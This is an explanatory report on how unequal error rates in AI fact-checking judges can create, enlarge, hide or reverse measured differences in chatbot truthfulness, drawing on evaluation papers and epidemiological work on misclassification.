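# How errors in AI fact-checking judges bias comparisons of model truthfulness

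## What an AI fact-checking judge does and what is being compared

An AI fact-checking judge is a language model, often with web search, that labels or scores factual claims for accuracy. Researchers use these judges to measure how truthful chatbots are, mainly because people check claims slowly. For *HalluHard*, a benchmark of hard questions for chatbots, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) recruited two postgraduate students to extract and check the claims in ten responses about research papers. The work took around ten hours for a little over 120 claims. A comparison of several chatbots can easily produce thousands of claims per chatbot.

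OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the GPT-5 models, describes a typical comparison. A judge with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. It marked 12.9% of the claims from the older GPT-4o as incorrect, against 9.6% for its successor, gpt-5-main (from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*). GPT-4o could look less truthful by these 3.3 points even if the two models were equally truthful, if the judge were slightly harsher on GPT-4o's way of writing or slightly worse at finding sources for the things it brings up.

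OpenAI checked the judge against people, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. They disagreed on one claim in four, while the two chatbots differ by about one in thirty. The newer chatbot is probably still better if the judge's mistakes affect both chatbots equally, but the 75% figure doesn't show whether they do. OpenAI staff also read through the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That supports the judge's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether its mistakes affect both chatbots equally.

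This is now a common way to measure truthfulness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT models released that August, uses the same kind of judge. It reports error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, but its section on hallucinations gives no figure for how well the judge agrees with people. The method goes back to FActScore (2023), which scored biographies. SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024) extended it to other subjects.

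Each side of such a comparison is called a condition. The conditions can be two chatbots, two prompts, or two political positions that one chatbot argues for.

### From a message to a percentage

A chatbot's message first has to be split into claims, usually by a language model following a written instruction. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, instructs the model to split compound sentences, add nothing, and "prefer recall over precision", meaning list a claim when in doubt. The number of claims depends on the instruction, and it is the denominator of the rates calculated later.

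Splitting also has no natural stopping point, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Their example is "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into two claims and then split further until one of the claims is "California exists". If the New York half were false, the same sentence would score 0 out of 1 when left whole, 1 out of 2 when split in two, and 2 out of 3 when "California exists" is also counted.

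Extraction can also change a claim's meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give a hypothetical sentence saying that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith expressed support for government regulations. An extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". The judge then finds evidence that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and rejects the claim, even though the original sentence was correct.

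Claim extraction isn't stable either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five training methods meant to make a model more factual. When they scored the same responses twice, they got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. This instability mostly adds noise, but an extractor can bias a comparison if it treats the conditions differently, for example because one chatbot writes long qualified sentences and the other writes bullet points. *EAVer* (2026), which presents a fact-checking agent, scores extraction separately from the verdicts. It matches the agent's claims one to one with a reference list, so both missed and superfluous claims lower the score. OpenAI's check on its GPT-5 judge could not detect either mistake, because people saw only claims that the judge had already extracted.

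The judge next decides which sentences contain a checkable claim. It should leave out opinions, advice and predictions, but even people disagree about which sentences qualify. Three annotators working for Metropolitansky and Larson sorted 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the end, after they discussed their disagreements. Some checkable claims are also not worth checking. In *WildClaims* (2025), a study of real chatbot conversations, human annotators thought only 40% of the claims from one automatic extractor and 64% from another were worth checking. Counting such claims favors a chatbot that pads its answers with safe, obvious facts. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, the share of supported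 claims fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general instructions, for every version of the model that wrote at length.

Then the judge searches for evidence. SAFE read only the snippets on a results page. Fan and colleagues explain that this can lead it to reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, or to accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it. Their own judge runs up to five rounds of searching and opens full web pages and PDFs. This helps, but a judge can still use only the evidence it finds. In the scoring that Amatya and colleagues used, a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. When they replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims dropped by about twenty points for versions that wrote at length, and two trained versions that had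 scored below the untrained model now scored above it. This kind of error is most common with obscure subjects, so a condition that brings up more of them will look less truthful.

The verdict may be a yes or no, a three-way choice (OpenAI's judge for open-ended prompts could mark a claim true, false or unsure), or a score from 0 to 100. Judges also differ in what they check. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the content, so a true statement with a bad citation fails. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, note that language models tend to avoid extreme categories. With scores, this can shrink the measured gap between chatbots. If a judge gives 85 to every accurate claim and 25 to every inaccurate one, two chatbots whose claims are 90% and 70% accurate would average 79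 and 67, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

Last, the evaluator averages the labels by condition and decides how to score responses that contain no claims. One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested left the model answering mostly in single words. Its precision (the share of its claims that the judge accepts) on general instructions was 0.101 when empty responses were scored as zero and 0.781 when they were excluded. The untrained model's precision was 0.618 with empty responses scored as zero, so changing the scoring rule moved the method from far below the untrained model to apparently above it. The average also doesn't account for relevant facts that the chatbot left out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore scores the share of relevant facts that a response covers separately from the share of its claims that are correct. In OpenAI's chart, gpt-5-main made fewer errors per claim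 than GPT-4o, but it also gave fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 compared with 6.8.

### The judge's mistakes, counted on 100 claims

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from human fact-checkers. The claims that have both a judge label and a reference label make up the validation sample. True accuracy is the share of a condition's claims that would count as accurate under the reference standard. These definitions treat the reference label as correct, even though human annotators sometimes disagree. Fan and colleagues' two students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgments, and the two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed on only 78%.

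Here is an invented judge on 100 claims from one chatbot:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: accurate | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Reference label: inaccurate | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

True accuracy is 80%. The eight accurate claims that the judge turned down are false rejections, and the six inaccurate claims that it let through are false acceptances. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts an accurate claim, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the probability that it rejects an inaccurate one, 14 out of 20, or 70%. Youden's J adds the two and subtracts one:

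J = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, and it would rate any chatbot as 100% accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this extreme case to show why raw judge scores mislead.

The judge in the table made 14 mistakes, but most of them cancel, so the accuracy it reports, 78%, is only two points too low. This −2 is the signed error, which is the judge's average minus the average reference label in a condition.

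Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for claims that are actually accurate and claims that are actually inaccurate. Many papers instead report how often the judge is right among the claims it accepts and among those it rejects. In the table, 72 of the 78 claims the judge accepts are accurate (92%), but only 14 of the 22 it rejects are inaccurate (64%). Real judges can show a similar gap. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. These percentages depend on how many of the claims were accurate to begin with, so they can't be read as sensitivity and specificity.

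Throughout this report, "positive" means "judged accurate", as it does for Lee and colleagues. Other papers use the opposite convention. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), a positive is a response that contains an unsupported claim, so a "false positive" there is a false rejection here, and sensitivity and specificity are swapped. The convention is worth checking first in any paper on the subject.

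### A level, a difference and a ranking

An evaluation can report how accurate one model is, how much two conditions differ in accuracy, or which condition is more accurate. The same judge may be good enough for one of these purposes but not another. To measure a single model's accuracy, the judge's signed error has to be near zero. To measure a difference, the judge can have a large error as long as it is the same in both conditions. A ranking can be correct even when the errors are unequal, as long as they differ by less than the true gap between the conditions.

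Amatya and colleagues provide an example of all three. They used one judge (GPT-4o) to grade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and then regraded the answers with another (gpt-oss-120b). The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, so measured accuracy depends a good deal on the judge. Its lead over the worst trained version was 24.6 points under the first judge and 28.0 under the second, so for most purposes that finding did not change. The two best versions, which had been about one point apart, swapped places, but neither differed significantly from the untrained model.

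What threatens a difference is differential error, meaning judge error whose rates differ between the conditions compared.

### Why one overall figure is the usual test

Papers rarely report sensitivity and specificity for each condition. They report one number for the whole validation sample, most often one of these:

- Agreement is the share of claims on which judge and reference label match, 86% in the table. Cohen's kappa is a version that subtracts the matches one would expect by chance, which brings it down to 0.58.
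- F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of accepted claims that are accurate. In the table it is 0.91.
- Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores.

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported an agreement rate between AI judges and human experts. The median was 0.83, and the range was 0.66 to 0.96. To pass the test in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a judge must first have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and then a kappa close to that between humans.

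The time it takes people to check claims probably explains much of the habit. Fan and colleagues' students spent ten hours on 120 or so claims. If half of those claims came from each of two chatbots, and one in ten was inaccurate, each chatbot would have only six inaccurate claims, too few to estimate specificity. Pooling the sample gives a percentage that looks respectable. The habit is also partly inherited. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Balanced Accuracy* that measures like kappa come from human annotation, where the question is whether two raters are consistent with each other.

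All of these figures can make a bad judge look good. On the 100 claims above, a judge that accepted everything would score 80% agreement and an F1 of 0.89, barely below the judge in the table. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge that checked whether descriptions were faithful agreed with the paper's authors on 102 of 105 cases by calling every description faithful, including the three that weren't. F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. If "positive" meant "judged inaccurate", the F1 of the judge in the table would drop from 0.91 to 0.67 with no change in any verdict. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so a judge that scored every claim ten points too low would still correlate perfectly with the human scores.

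Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. They recommend J because, when a judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the measured difference is J times the true difference. In their 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain agreement and 61.7% for F1. The recommendation seems right for judges whose error rates are the same on every model, as they were in the simulation. If a judge's error rates differ between models, neither a pooled J nor a pooled F1 will show it.

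Crayton measured how much error rates can vary within a pooled figure, using 288 responses from six models under six prompts. Another language model supplied the reference labels. The pooled F1 was 0.916, but the false rejection rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates are rough because there were only 48 responses per prompt, and Crayton's test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

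## How unequal judge errors turn into false differences

The share of claims that a judge accepts depends on the condition's true accuracy (θ) and on the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). The judge accepts a fraction Se of the accurate claims and a fraction 1 − Sp of the inaccurate ones, so the share judged accurate, p, is:

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Subtracting the true accuracy leaves the signed error, b:

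b = p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se)

The first term is the false acceptances and the second is the false rejections, both as shares of all the condition's claims.

With two conditions, A and B, each measured share is the true accuracy plus the signed error. Taking one from the other gives:

(p_A − p_B) − (θ_A − θ_B) = b_A − b_B

So the measured difference is off by the difference between the two signed errors. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

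Epidemiologists had already studied this problem when comparing how common a disease is in two groups of people, where a wrong diagnosis corresponds to a judge's wrong verdict. In 1954, Bross examined how such mistakes affect the usual significance tests and noted that their direction depends on the disease. Doctors miss many cases of some diseases and overdiagnose others because other diseases resemble them. Crayton, who applies the identity to comparisons between prompts, credits it to Bross and to Copeland and colleagues (1977).

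### A ten-point gap between equally accurate chatbots

Suppose that 80% of the claims from each of two chatbots are accurate, but the judge is stricter with chatbot B. Here is what happens to 100 claims from each:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 80 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False rejections | 4 | 12 |
| False acceptances | 4 | 2 |
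| Claims judged accurate | 80 | 70 |
| Signed error | 0 | −10 |

The ten-point gap between A and B comes entirely from the judge's errors, but the usual validation figures would not reveal this. The judge agrees with the reference labels on 92% of A's claims and 86% of B's, or 89% overall. The pooled F1 is 0.93. Youden's J is 0.75 for A, for B and for the pooled sample, so reporting it separately for each chatbot would not reveal the problem either. A researcher would see the problem only by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each chatbot.

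Collecting more claims doesn't help either, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 independent claims per chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 14 points, and with 10,000, from about 9 to 11.

Sensitivity and specificity both differ by ten points here, but the sensitivity difference contributes more to the false gap. It applies to the 80% of claims that are accurate and accounts for eight points of the gap, while the specificity difference applies to the other 20% and accounts for two. When most claims are accurate, a difference in how often the judge rejects accurate claims biases a comparison more than an equal difference in how often it accepts false ones.

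Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, studied the same kind of comparison with realistic error rates for medical screening and found that most of the bias came from the false positive rates, especially the difference between them. This makes sense because healthy people usually far outnumber sick people in screening, so errors about healthy people affect the comparison most.

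Even small differences in sensitivity can matter. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the gap was 3.3 points. If 90% of each chatbot's claims were accurate, a judge whose sensitivity was 3.7 points lower on GPT-4o than on gpt-5-main would produce that whole gap.

### How a true gap can shrink, grow, vanish or reverse

Rearranging the first formula makes the other cases easier to see:

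p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

Measured accuracy equals the judge's false acceptance rate when true accuracy is zero, and it rises by J points for each point of true accuracy, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, the false acceptance rate cancels out of the comparison, and the measured gap is J times the true gap. For example, suppose two chatbots have true accuracies of 90% and 80%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. J is then 0.75, the measured accuracies are 82.5% and 75%, and the true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.5.

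Gullen, Bearman and Johnson give the same rule for disease rates in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968) and credit it to a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb. The shrinkage reduces statistical power, so an evaluator in the example would need about 2.4 times as many claims to detect the gap as with a perfect judge.

Gullen and colleagues also calculated the effect of recording people in the wrong group. If 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy get the wrong diagnosis, the measured difference between two groups shrinks to 80% of its true size. If 10% of the people in each of two equally large groups are also recorded in the wrong group, it shrinks to 64%. Most chatbot comparisons correctly record which model wrote each claim. But some studies use a classifier to sort answers into conditions, such as left-leaning and right-leaning, and then errors in sorting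 and in judging both shrink the difference.

If the error rates differ, the starting points no longer cancel. For the stricter and more lenient treatment of chatbots B and A above, the lines have the same slope of 0.75, but A's starts at 20% and B's at 10%. The measured gap is therefore 0.75 times the true gap, plus ten points in A's favor:

| True accuracy, A | True accuracy, B | True gap (A − B) | Measured gap (A − B) | Effect |
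|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | +10 | Created |
| 85% | 80% | +5 | +13.75 | Enlarged |
| 80% | 93.3% | −13.3 | 0 | Hidden |
| 80% | 90% | −10 | +2.5 | Reversed |

In the last row, B makes half as many errors as A and still comes out behind.

Small true gaps are the easiest to reverse, and they are what companies usually look for when they adjust a product. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyzes the case where a product team has an AI judge score the outputs of an old and a new version. The measured improvement keeps its sign if the judge is equally accurate on both versions, but the sign can flip if the judge's accuracy depends on the version. Schultzberg calls this arm-dependent error, after the arms of a trial.

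In Schultzberg's example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives a J of 0.85. The new version raises the share of good outputs by two points, to 65%. If the judge's error rates were the same on both versions, it would show an improvement of 1.7 points. But if its sensitivity is three points lower on the new version, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, it wrongly rejects another 3% of the good outputs, which is 1.95% of all outputs. The judge then reports a decline of 0.25 points.

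If the team knows only that neither error rate differs by more than three points between versions, a measured decline of 0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points. The team therefore learns almost nothing about whether the new version is better. With 1,000 tasks per version and a true improvement of 1.6 points, the three-point deficit gives the measured change the wrong sign 58% of the time. More tasks would push that share toward 100%, because the expected measured change is itself negative.

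Schultzberg assumed these error rates to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them in a real judge. The calculation shows that slightly unequal error rates can reverse a small gap, but not how often judges' error rates are that unequal. Schultzberg suggests that replacing the model might cause unequal errors where a small prompt change would not. This seems plausible because a new model changes the writing more, but given the false rejection rates in Crayton's audit, prompt changes might also cause unequal errors.

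### The same judge on different topics

A judge can treat both chatbots identically on every topic and still have different overall error rates for them if the chatbots talk about different topics.

Imagine that 80% of claims are accurate on every topic, for both chatbots. The judge's specificity is always 0.85. Its sensitivity is 0.95 on well-documented topics but only 0.75 on obscure ones, where it often can't find the evidence. It then accepts 79% of the claims on well-documented topics and 63% of the claims on obscure ones, whoever wrote them. The mix does the rest:

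| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on well-documented topics | 75% | 25% |
| Claims on obscure topics | 25% | 75% |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share judged accurate | 75% | 67% |

B looks eight points less truthful because it brings up harder subjects. Giving both chatbots the same prompts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since one may answer a question about a city with its population and the other with the name of its second mayor. The same arithmetic applies to anything else that affects the judge's error rates and is more common in one condition, such as claims containing numbers.

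Comparing the chatbots within each topic, or weighting both to the same mix of topics, removes the false gap in this example completely, but only if the topic labels are right. Sander Greenland showed in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) that adjusting for a badly measured background factor removes only part of its influence. If a classifier put 10% of the claims above under the wrong topic, each within-topic comparison would still show a false gap of 3.4 points, a bit under half of the original eight. Broad topics can also leave a false gap. "Politics", for example, includes both well-documented and obscure subjects, and two chatbots can differ in how much they discuss each.

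### Scores from 0 to 100

The identity also holds for judges that give scores. The measured gap between two average scores is wrong by the difference between the judge's average errors in the two conditions. Errors that average to zero within a condition don't affect the expected gap, however large they are.

IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, distinguishes location bias, which moves all measurements up or down, from scale bias, which makes the error depend on the true value. In its example, men reported how much protein they ate. Men who ate 68 grams a day reported about 55 on average, and men who ate 158 grams reported about 97, so a true difference of 90 grams shrank to 42. The same distinction applies to the yes-or-no judge, whose location bias is the false acceptance rate and whose scale is J. If either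 differs between two chatbots, the judge can create a gap between their scores.

Correlation with human scores is a poor safeguard because it doesn't change when a judge shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a judge matches the human scores on chatbot A's claims but scores each of chatbot B's claims ten points lower. Its scores correlate perfectly with the human scores for each chatbot, yet it creates a false gap of ten points between them. The correlation would be just as high if the judge subtracted 20 or 30 points, so a high correlation for each chatbot doesn't limit the size of the false gap.

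Pooling the two conditions lowers the correlation only slightly. If the human scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 25 points in both conditions, and half the sample comes from each, the pooled correlation is 0.98. A judge with no other errors could score B 37 points too low and still pass the 0.80 threshold used in *Judge's Verdict*. A judge whose errors were purely random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points, would fail with a correlation of 0.78, even though it would measure the gap correctly on average.

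### When noise only weakens an effect

Unequal judge errors can create a false difference between models, but many researchers believe that measurement error can only make a real difference look smaller. If they were right, a gap found with an imperfect judge would be safe to report, and the true gap might be larger. Gullen and colleagues drew this conclusion in 1968, writing that an investigator who knows nothing about the classification errors can still take some comfort because "the comparison is a conservative one".

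Their mathematics is right, but it assumes that error rates are the same in both groups and that mistakes about the disease are independent of mistakes about the group. They left out the case where the two kinds of mistake are related, remarking that there may be no "nice" relationship there. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and has the same error rates for both models, then on average it can't create or enlarge a gap between them, and it can't reverse one as long as J is above zero.

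However, the error rates have to be exactly the same in both groups, or "non-differential". Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) warn in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that small departures from this can produce substantial bias in the other direction. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* adds examples in which the rates are almost equal and the difference still comes out too large.

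The same effect can occur with an AI judge. If two chatbots are 82% and 80% accurate, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 on both, the measured gap is 1.5 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 2. If the judge's sensitivity is instead 0.91 on the better chatbot, the measured gap rises to 2.3 points. So when the true gap is small, roughly equal error rates don't guarantee that the measured gap understates it.

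A judge that treats both chatbots the same can still create a false difference between them when claims fall into more than two categories. Jurek and colleagues make this point about errors in recording who was exposed to a hazard, and something similar happens with verdicts. Suppose that 10% of each chatbot's claims are false, while 5% of A's and 20% of B's can't be settled either way. A judge that marks 80% of the false claims, 40% of the unsettled ones and none of the accurate ones as false would mark 10% of A's claims and 16% of B's as false.

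*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) explains that the rule that errors unrelated to anything else only shrink an estimate toward zero holds for least squares regression with a single predictor. With several predictors, or in a nonlinear model such as logistic regression, even these errors can push an estimate away from zero. Evaluators often use such models to adjust for topic or length.

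Finally, the rule describes the average result over many repetitions of a study. Jurek and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 10,000 people each, half of them exposed to a hazard that raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%. The exposure records had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, both for people who fell ill and for those who didn't. The average estimate of the risk ratio was 1.28, below the true 1.5, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the individual studies overestimated the ratio, and 9% pointed in the wrong direction. When the baseline risk was 10%, and there were many more cases of disease, hardly any studies made either error. So a single comparison on a small set of claims can overstate a gap by chance, even if the judge has the same error rates for both chatbots.

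### Errors that follow a predictor

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a classifier's errors are related to the other variables in a study. They generated data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 observations with known relationships between the variables, had a simulated classifier label one variable, and ran the regression a researcher would run. The classifier labeled a predictor in two of the four simulations and the outcome in the other two. In each pair, the errors were random in one simulation and related to another variable in the other.

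The classifiers were about equally accurate in all four simulations, between 72% and 74%. When a classifier labeled a predictor and made random errors, the estimated effect was too close to zero. When its errors were correlated with the outcome, at only −0.17, the estimate had the wrong sign. The fourth simulation is closest to a comparison of truthfulness, because the classifier labels the outcome (as a judge does) and its errors are correlated with a predictor (such as which chatbot wrote the claim). That correlation was 0.1, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe the resulting bias as dramatic. In every simulation, estimates from the 100 to 400 human-labeled observations alone were less precise but right on average.

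Correlations as small as 0.1 or 0.17 can accompany a sizable false gap. In the example with chatbots A and B, the correlation between the judge's errors and the chatbot is only 0.15, yet the false gap is ten points.

The effect also appears in real data. TeBlunthuis and colleagues took 448,000 news-site comments that people had rated for toxicity and also labeled them with Google's Perspective classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate, but its errors had a correlation of 0.12 with whether a comment disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity, because it too often labeled such comments toxic. In a regression with Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship disappeared when the human labels were used.

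Few researchers checked for this. Of the 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

### How often AI labels change the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. People had already labeled the texts, and the researchers had 18 language models label them again with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

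They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half of the groupings came from information in the original data and the rest from keywords, such as whether a text contains the word "economy". For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with the AI labels, and checked whether both gave the same answer at the 5% significance level. Comparing two chatbots is the same kind of test, with "accurate" in place of "right-wing".

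The results for the best model and for two points of reference were:

| Labels from | Difference found where human labels show none | Difference missed | Difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Baumann and colleagues average two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no difference and one for hypotheses where they do, to get an overall risk of a wrong conclusion. This risk is 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models. Because it is an average of two rates, it is not the share of all 2,361 conclusions that were wrong.

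The first column is the most relevant here. Random labels rarely create a false difference, because random guessing is equally bad in both groups. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but created false differences three times as often, most likely because its errors were more common in one group or differed in direction between the groups. Baumann and colleagues also compared the models' labels with artificial labels that had the same F1 score but random errors. On several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions.

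Part of the 26% is less serious because the human labels are only a sample, so a result just short of significance may reflect a real difference that happened to reach significance with the AI labels. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the AI labels produced a significant difference close to 70% of the time. But the error rate was still high for p-values far from the threshold. The test was also lenient because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and those are probably harder for a model as well.

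Accurate labels gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. A regression across all tasks explained only 15% of the variation in this risk, and F1 accounted for less than 8% of that explained variation. Even when GPT-4o detected a difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

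The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Current models would surely mislabel fewer texts, but it is harder to say how much this would improve the conclusions. Going from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 70 billion only lowered the risk from 37% to 32%. Most of the tasks are also unlike fact-checking with web search. On two of the few that come close, the factuality task and one of the political ideology tasks, the risk was above 65% for some models.

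The choice of judge and prompt can also create or reverse a difference. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false difference 70% of the time. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers fix the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. An evaluator who tries several judges and keeps the one with the clearest result may be picking the one with the most unequal errors.

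## Evidence that judge errors vary with politics, topic and language

A judge that rejects more claims from one political side isn't necessarily biased, because the two sides may differ in true accuracy. A chatbot told to argue that vaccines cause autism, for example, has few accurate facts to draw on. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of accurate claims and rejects 80% of inaccurate ones on both sides of an issue, and 85% of one side's claims are accurate, compared with 70% of the other's. The judge rejects 20.5% of the first side's claims and 31% of the second's, so the measured gap is 10.5 points, smaller than the true gap of 15. Equal rejection rates don't prove that a judge is fair either, since extra false rejections on the more accurate side can hide a true difference.

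To find differential error, researchers need claims whose accuracy they already know. They can compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels on each side, give it the same claims in two versions, or use only claims they know to be false.

Even with reference labels, a judge's overall error rate can mislead because it depends on the share of claims that are true. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to estimate how misleading social media posts are, and tested it on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. The model recognized 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones. These rates depend partly on the cutoff score for counting a claim as false. The full-sized model, with its own cutoff, recognized 90.8% and 65.7%, respectively.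 If GPT-5.4 mini had the same error rates on true and false claims in every group, it would be wrong on 12% of claims in a group where one in ten is true, and on 28% in a group where half are true. So a higher overall error rate for one party, topic or language shows differential error only if the share of true claims is about the same.

### Why errors might follow politics or topic

Language models learn during training to associate certain sources and phrases with credibility. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. A judge that does the same could discount good evidence for an accurate claim because the evidence comes from a right-leaning outlet.

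Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, found a similar preference. They gave three models a list of ten news outlets (four left, three center and three right) and asked for headlines that supported or refuted 12 political statements. When GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept to the list, they mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN. Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never named an outlet from the list. Nearly all the headlines matched no real article, so the preference probably came from training rather than from what the outlets had published. But Proma and colleagues told the models whether each statement was true, so the experiment can't show whether the preference leads to wrong verdicts.

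A judge with web search also depends on what the search finds. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that most models are worse at matching a claim to an existing fact-check when the claim isn't in English. If the judge rejects claims when it finds no support for them, it will wrongly reject more true claims in other languages.

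Fact-checkers don't cover all politicians and subjects equally. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), a study of American fact-checks from 2008 to 2023, false statements were 88% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 27% less likely to mention Republicans. False and true statements may really differ in whom they mention, so this doesn't show that the fact-checkers were unfair. But a judge trained on these fact-checks could learn to treat the mention of a Democrat as a sign that a claim is false.

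Claims can also be newer than the judge's training data. A judge without search then has to guess or abstain, and even with search it may find little, because few people have written about the event yet. A chatbot that argues against the current government may bring up more recent events than one that defends an old policy.

Many political claims mix fact with evaluation. Suppose a chatbot writes that a reckless tax cut added $1 trillion to the national debt. If the figure is right and the reference standard covers only the figure, a judge that rejects the sentence because of the word "reckless" makes a false rejection. A judge with political leanings might make this error more often on one side's claims.

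### Fact-checking American political claims

DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive, which they had collected from its start in 2007 through October 2024. The models had to choose the same label as PolitiFact from six options, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they didn't have enough information. Some models could search the web. In a separate condition, the researchers gave each model summaries of the six PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. The share of correct labels for three of the models was:

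| Model | On its own | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

Search didn't help Gemini, which almost never cited a web page. Reasoning models did only slightly better than non-reasoning ones, and the best of them, o1, got 42% right without search. The summaries raised macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the six labels, by an average of 233%.

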